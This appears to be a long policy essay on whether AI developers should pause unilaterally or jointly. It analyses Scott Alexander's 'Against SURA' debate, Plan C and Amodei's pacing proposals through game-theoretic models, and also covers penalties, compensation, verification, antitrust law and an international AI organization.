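In November 2026, a dispute about unilateral pauses followed *Against SURA*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alexander's definition of the term. Under that definition, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees must quit, including those who work on safety, and a country must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China keeps racing.

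Alexander supports other kinds of pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks an opponent who keeps answering a proposal for a mutual pause as if it were unilateral. In a later reply to critics, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and the second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves.

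That second choice belongs to what Alexander calls Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Safety-minded companies would first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together and concentrate on making one AI safe. They would release it just before less careful companies catch up.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. A developer that stopped alone now would give up the lead that Plan C needs. This argument assumes that careless rivals will keep racing whatever the leader does, and that their AI would be more dangerous than the leader's. It also assumes that the safety-minded companies are in something like a stag hunt with one another, since otherwise each would be tempted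 to break the joint pause.

A comment by RogerDearnaley under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) puts illustrative numbers on the difference between developers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it quickly, 60% if a rival does, and 95% if there is a general halt. If the careful company would win the race half the time, racing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome and stopping alone gives 60%. A permanent stop would then be worthwhile only if it had at least a 29% chance of causing a general halt.

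In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander is attacking a weak version of the idea. Irving proposes a pause in which the company moves its staff to safety research and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if others don't follow. In the example above, if a failed pause cut the company's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, the pause would need only about a 7% chance of producing a general halt to be worthwhile. Irving's case holds even if rivals are unlikely to follow, provided that a failed pause does the company little harm and the company really would restart.

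Irving also disputes that a conditional agreement is easier to get than a lone pause. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and adjust the definition to fit what others do. If it instead promises to pause when others do, it has to act on ambiguous evidence about their behaviour, which Irving says companies rarely do. But a company that tries a trial pause also has to rely on ambiguous evidence when it decides whether its rivals have followed.

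The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that a lead lets a company take costly precautions, such as monitoring its models more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so a pause now would use up the lead too early. His argument holds only if the risk is low today and the lead will still exist when the risk is high.

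That lead may be short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month for a late pause. The gap with China is larger. StanislavKrym, replying to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, compares models on an index of capabilities and finds that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was about six months behind the American frontier. Plan C could therefore allow a pause of several months if all the leading American companies joined, but perhaps only weeks if one refused.

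Decker adds that nobody will ever be certain that an AI is safe, so a pause that waits for certainty would never end. That objection doesn't apply to a trial pause with a fixed end date. People also disagree about whether a general halt would become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) fears that investment would dry up and be hard to revive. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the world is unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. If one company paused alone, investors could move their money to a rival, which would make restarting harder for that company but not for the industry.

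Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But Mowshowitz expects reasonable forms of stopping to improve the odds even under Plan C, partly because people who quit and raise the alarm get attention. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing leads others to race. If so, the 60% chance in RogerDearnaley's example that things go well under a rival could rise, because a rival under less pressure might build its AI more carefully. This argument depends on rivals or governments responding to what the leader does, so it fails against a rival that would race just as fast without competitors.

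Anthropic's chief executive takes a position closer to Alexander's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but supports slowing down. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's good practices instead. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies usually become more interested in the practice. A pause might spread the same way if enough researchers preferred to work for companies that paused. But a rival gives up much more by pausing than by, for example, admitting outside evaluators.

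Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to accelerate. The reasoning in both is that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should build it first. If several developers reason this way, each will see the others as careless rivals it has to beat. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap".

### Is it wrong to take part?

In the example with chances of 80% and 60%, a careful company that joins the race lowers the overall chance of disaster from 40% to 30%. But if it wins, it will have imposed a 20% chance of disaster on people who never agreed to it. Someone who judges actions only by their results would approve of joining, but a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, might not. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, but he thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason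 not to stop.

Buterin appeals to the Golden Rule and to Kant, arguing that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander replies that if the better side tries hard to reach a bargain and fails, it isn't obliged to surrender. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to give up or good people to desert its army. He also doesn't think a country should scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

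Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

Ukraine's army is defending people against an attack, whereas Pace's citizens create a second threat to the people they say they are protecting. An AI company is more like the citizens if its own AI could cause the catastrophe. Alexander can still answer that the total danger is lower when the careful company takes part, but someone who thinks no one has the right to impose such a risk won't accept that answer.

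This moral objection can hold even if rivals would race on, but it doesn't show that stopping would make anyone safer. It can still affect the game, because a developer that would never build dangerous AI holds back whatever its rivals do, as in the harmony game. A rival with stag hunt payoffs could trust that developer completely, while a rival with prisoner's dilemma or chicken payoffs could race past it without fearing that it would race in response.

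### What a trial pause costs and reveals

Anthropic's delay gives some idea of how far a trial pause would set a developer back, although Amodei presented it as a way to improve security and alignment, not an offer to rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

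Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic keeps to this policy while AI takes over more of its research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

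Rivals learn little from a pause that sets a developer back only a few days, because a developer that intended to race could accept that delay too. Stopping all capability research for six weeks would be a much stronger signal and a much greater sacrifice.

Lifland favours a stronger version for countries. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A six-month lead is long enough to try this, but too short for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires.

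Rivals need time to learn about the pause, check that it is real, decide what to do, and act in a way that outsiders can see. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, just over a month before it could end. A rival in the middle of a long training run might have no new run to postpone before then.

Even a visible response can be ambiguous. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and moved its computing power to later stages, as it would have done anyway. RogerDearnaley notes that OpenAI had also slowed down by about the same amount that autumn because of safety problems. Someone who knew only the dates might think one company was following the other.

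Suppose the pauser starts with 30% confidence that its rival will follow. A rival that is following has a 60% chance of visibly slowing down within six weeks, and a rival that is not following has a 30% chance of appearing to slow down for unrelated reasons. If the pauser sees a slowdown, its confidence rises to 46%, barely above the 44% it needs in the stag hunt. If it sees none, its confidence falls to 20%, although the rival may only have been slow to react.

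A longer pause would give clearer evidence. If six months raised the first chance to 90% and lowered the second to 10%, seeing a slowdown would raise the pauser's confidence to 79%, and seeing none would lower it to about 5%. But six months is roughly the American lead over China, and longer than the usual gap between American companies.

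## Measures that change the game

A pause by one developer doesn't change its rivals' payoffs. Governments, and developers acting together, can change those payoffs or what developers know about each other. The table shows how several such measures affect the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which the risk of catastrophe is 5% whether one developer races or both do. In that game, T is 0.5, R is 0, P is −0.45 and S is −1.4, so temptation (T − R) is 0.5 and fear (P − S) is 0.95.

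| Measure | What it changes | Effect on this game |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for racing | Lowers T and P | Stag hunt above 0.5, harmony above 0.95 |
| Compensation for the developer left behind | Raises S | Chicken above 0.95 |
| Winner shares its gains with the loser | Lowers T and raises S | Stag hunt above about 0.53 |
| Evidence that AI is more dangerous | Lowers T, P and S | Stag hunt once the risk passes 10% |
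| Verification | Raises confidence and shortens detection | None on its own if developers choose only once |

Evidence of danger lowers S as well as T and P, so most of the fear remains unless the evidence shows that a second racer adds to the risk. In a stag hunt, evidence helps: raising the estimated risk from 12% to 20% cuts the confidence each developer needs that the other will hold back from 81% to 44%. In chicken, evidence can backfire if it reaches only one developer, because that developer then yields while its rival keeps racing.

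### Penalties and liability

Suppose a government fines every developer that races. A racing developer pays the fine whatever its rival does, so T and P fall by the same amount.

| Fine | Temptation | Fear | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.35 | Stag hunt | 78% |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.15 | Stag hunt | 33% |
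| 1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | Harmony | None |

With a fine of 0.6, both developers might obey the law or both might break it. A government that can't raise the fine above 0.95 also has to assure each developer that the other is obeying, for example by publishing inspection results.

Deterrence depends on the penalty a developer expects. If it thinks it has an even chance of escaping detection, the fine must exceed 1, the whole value of winning, to remove the temptation to cheat. A company may not own enough to pay that. Blocking the release of its model, or shutting down the data centre that trained it, would directly remove the gain from cheating. Threatening sabotage also penalises racing, but it risks war.

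The penalty has to apply to every serious rival. If only developer A faces a fine of 0.7, B still races, so A races too and pays the fine. If A's fine is above 0.95, A holds back and B races alone.

Liability is a penalty that a developer pays only if its AI does harm. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks prefers liability to having regulators approve models. It could work for accidents whose damages a company can afford. If racing carried a 30% chance of an accident that cost the developer 2 in damages, the expected penalty would be 0.6, enough to produce a stag hunt. But no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Amodei, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, asks for regulation in addition to liability and says that obeying the regulations should not protect a company from being sued.

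Developers in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to welcome a penalty that binds them all, since each would get 0 instead of −0.45. Penalties are much harder to introduce in a deadlock. In the earlier example with a 1% risk, any fine below about 1.5 leaves racing dominant, and both developers would lobby against a larger one.

### Paying the developer left behind

Another approach is to reduce the harm from losing. Suppose an outside fund pays 1 to any developer that holds back while its rival races. S rises from −1.4 to −0.4, slightly better than the −0.45 from a mutual race, so fear is no longer a reason to race.

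Paying a developer that is left behind removes the fear of holding back alone, but not the temptation to race. A developer whose rival has stopped gets no payment for holding back, so its payoff is still 0.5 if it races and 0 if it holds back. The game therefore becomes chicken. One developer races, the other holds back and takes the payment, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 5%.

Paying every developer that holds back, whatever its rival does, would raise both R and S. This would have the same effect on temptation and fear as a fine of the same size, so a payment between 0.5 and 0.95 would produce a stag hunt.

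Compensating only the developer left behind works much better if the game is already a stag hunt. When the risk is 20%, there is no temptation and fear is 0.8, so any payment above 0.8 makes holding back the dominant strategy. The same measure can turn a stag hunt into harmony and a prisoner's dilemma into chicken.

The winner could also compensate the loser out of its own gains, which would lower T and raise S. In the 5% example, temptation disappears once the winner gives up more than about 0.53 of the 1 it gained, but some fear remains until winning and losing are worth the same. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, developers would promise in advance to share enormous profits with society. That would also lower T, but it would reduce fear less, because a developer that lost the race would still be worse off than one that won.

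A promise to pay a rival later is hard to believe. *The IAEA Solution* explains that a leader has no reason to keep paying a follower once the follower is too far behind to compete. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single payment in advance also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids both problems, since it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

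Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. It offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances with nuclear powers contributed to this result. Some critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology, and this worry may be greater for AI, since techniques that improve a medical or commercial system can also improve a dangerous one.

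This bargain suits a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either side can go back to racing. It fails when the leader no longer worries about the follower's threat to race.

### Commitments that wait for enough signatures

A developer can promise to hold back if its rivals do too, as Anthropic did in June. The promise can also have a threshold, so that nobody has to act until enough developers have signed.

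In the stag hunt with a 20% risk, stopping is worthwhile for a developer only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will stop too. It doesn't need that confidence to sign an agreement that takes effect only when both have signed, because it can race as before if the rival refuses, and both can expect to do better if the rival signs. Each still has to believe that the other will comply once the agreement is in force, but a signature is some evidence of that.

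The threshold is difficult to set. Suppose there are four developers and the agreement takes effect once three sign. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each wants to be the one that stays outside and races past the other three, so they may all wait. Requiring all four signatures removes this advantage, because a single refusal leaves everyone racing. But it also lets any developer block the agreement or demand concessions for joining. A follower that prefers a race to a freeze would refuse to sign.

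Agreements can also end by mistake. Suppose four developers sign one that lapses as soon as any of them seems to cheat. If each has a 1% chance per month of setting off a false alarm, the agreement has only a 62% chance of lasting a year. A period for investigating complaints would help, but it would also give a real cheat more time.

Developers need to agree on what triggers a pause as well. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes using tests for dangerous capabilities, and describes four versions of the scheme:

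- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree together to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, which all agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The shared auditor would spare developers from interpreting each other's behaviour. In a stag hunt, that might be enough. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, developers would sign the first three versions of the agreement and then break them, unless they carried penalties. The fourth version could include penalties large enough to remove the temptation to break it.

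### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

Developers might also choose whether to expose themselves to penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) studies this choice by extending the race model from *To regulate or not*. In the extended model, safe work costs more and takes longer, and a winner that worked unsafely may lose everything.

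With the paper's settings, two teams that never change their approach are in a deadlock if the risk to an unsafe winner is below about 34%. They are in a prisoner's dilemma between 34% and 67%, and in a stag hunt at almost all higher risks. As in the earlier model, unsafe work spreads unless the risk is above about 78%.

Before the race, each team can commit to working safely, and the agreement holds only if both do. A team that commits and then works unsafely can face a sanction that slows it down. The sanction can come from an outside institution or from the other team, which also loses some speed by imposing it. A team that declines to commit faces no sanction. But most teams that are willing to commit will work unsafely if the other team declines, so a team can't take advantage of their caution by declining.

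Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 teams that tended to copy the more successful ones. At low risk, most teams declined to commit to safety and worked unsafely. At intermediate risk, teams that committed, kept their word and punished cheats took over. At high risk, most worked safely without needing a commitment. When sanctions greatly reduced the payoff of the partner that imposed them, some teams promised to be safe and then cheated.

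The researchers compared voluntary commitments with a system that punished all unsafe work. When punishment was effective and placed little burden on those imposing it, that system made teams cautious even at low risks, where society would have gained from faster development. When punishment was less efficient, unsafe work remained common across much of the range of risk where safety was better for everyone. Voluntary commitments reduced both problems. Results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions, though weaker sanctions worked less well.

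The freedom to decline is harmless in this model because a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone, a developer that openly refuses to sign is as dangerous as one that signs and cheats. The model also has only two teams, and each can see how the other worked in the previous round. Commitments with sanctions work in the prisoner's dilemma, where they remove the gain from breaking a promise, but they don't restrain developers in a deadlock, who never promise anything.

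### Verification

Sanctions depend on finding out who is racing. With a fine of 1, inspectors have to catch a racer more than half the time to turn the 5% prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and more than 95% of the time to turn it into harmony.

In a stag hunt, inspection can help even without a fine. Suppose that, when the risk is 20%, a developer needs to be 44% confident that its rival is holding back before it will do the same, but it is only 40% confident. An inspection catches a racer 80% of the time and never accuses an innocent developer. If the inspection finds nothing, the developer's confidence rises to 77%, and it holds back. If the inspection caught only 10% of racers, finding nothing would raise the developer's confidence to just 43%, which isn't enough.

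*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of the technical tools had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. The methods that rely on people could start sooner because they need no new hardware.

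Outside evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that satellite images and electricity meters don't show, such as what a training run is for. Amodei calls them the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. Anthropic's version gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access.

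Karpf doubts that this will work without the government. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines for disobedience are severe. Evaluators who earn much less than the staff they check may also hope to join the company. Karpf compares the evaluators instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

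The lack of fines matters less in a stag hunt, where rivals need only know whether the others are holding back. The evaluators' lack of independence matters in every game, because rivals won't trust a clean report from evaluators who depend on the company they evaluate. The detection lag matters too, because even a trustworthy report has to arrive before a cheat can build a decisive lead.

Verification alone can be enough to secure mutual restraint in a stag hunt, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, it can encourage a developer to race.

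### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's two essays combine several of these measures. The September essay proposes steps, and the November essay adds five principles for legislation and some measures that Anthropic is taking on its own.

| Proposal | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic has begun; a law would bind every frontier company |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic alone |
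| A delay of at least six weeks in pre-training, and a pause in launches | Anthropic alone |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in democratic countries | Rival companies, with government support |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Lawmakers |
| Risk assessments when training or internal use begins, and mandatory outside testing | Lawmakers |
| Power to block training, internal use or release if safety hasn't kept up with capability | Lawmakers |
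| Coordination with China | Governments |

Anthropic isn't firmly bound even by its own steps, since Amodei describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days has attracted criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from losing control, waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days in total. Häggström thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait whether or not its rivals do, as a developer in a harmony game would. A developer that accepts a short delay alone but wants a law before accepting a longer one probably fears being overtaken.

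Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates assume that the wait started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model.

Government power to block a model would act as a penalty on racing. Lifland supports it but expects disputes, because risk assessment can't yet establish when a model is too dangerous. He prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors should also find a cap easier to check than a judgement about safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to pace, with little setup time.

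A law like this could solve a prisoner's dilemma between American companies but not one between the United States and China, because Chinese developers would be free to overtake American ones if the delays used up the American lead. The many years of slowdown that Lifland wants would therefore probably require an international agreement. Coordination with China has made modest progress so far. Amodei welcomes White House steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could spread evidence of danger but wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

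### Antitrust law

Coordination between rival companies raises an antitrust problem. Price-fixing is a standard example of a prisoner's dilemma, since each company in a cartel would gain by undercutting the others. Antitrust law helps keep companies in that dilemma by punishing agreements not to compete, and an agreement to slow down AI can look like such an agreement.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

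The legal risk of joining an agreement lowers R, the payoff from holding back together. A fine of 0.7 on racing turns the 5% prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only because racing past a paused rival is then worth −0.2, less than the 0 from mutual restraint. If joining the agreement exposed each company to an expected legal loss of 0.3, mutual restraint would be worth −0.3, and racing past a paused rival would again be the better choice. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so companies might be unable to use the kind of sanctions Han and colleagues describe.

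Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff had proposed an exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Sharing such information is a much smaller step than agreeing on a pace of development. Constantin points out that companies in the European Union can't ask for individual exemptions, because the EU abolished them in 2004.

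Critics see the request as self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". The French company Mistral and others accuse their US rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance, according to Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*. The suspicion is reasonable, because competitors would slow down together under either a cartel or a sincere safety agreement. But a safety agreement does not need to cover prices or harmless products, and its members should be willing to let outsiders inspect it.

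The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law allows safety benefits to offset harm to competition, citing a Supreme Court decision against a society of engineers.

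In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. US enforcers haven't taken a position. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a top official wants to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them.

A waiver or an official letter would help companies in a stag hunt, which mainly need to agree on terms and reassure each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, permission to make an agreement doesn't remove the temptation to break it. A law that set the pace for everyone would deal with both problems, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

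### An international body

No government can fine a foreign state, but states can restrict trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to support an International AI Organization. The organization would set minimum standards and certify the countries that enforce them, not individual companies. Each country would regulate its own developers. International aviation and shipping bodies offer partial models.

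Certified countries could refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those countries. The import ban would make racing outside the system less profitable, which lowers T and P, and the export ban would slow it. Certification could depend on a country's willingness to apply both bans, so that members couldn't easily leave enforcement to others.

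The pressure on an outsider depends on how much it needs the members' markets and chips. A small state that hoped to profit by hosting reckless developers might lose more than it gained, even if it was in a prisoner's dilemma with the members. A great power with its own chip industry and a large home market could decide that the prize was worth the lost trade. If the United States and China both preferred racing over mutual restraint, as in the game of deadlock, neither would have much reason to join.
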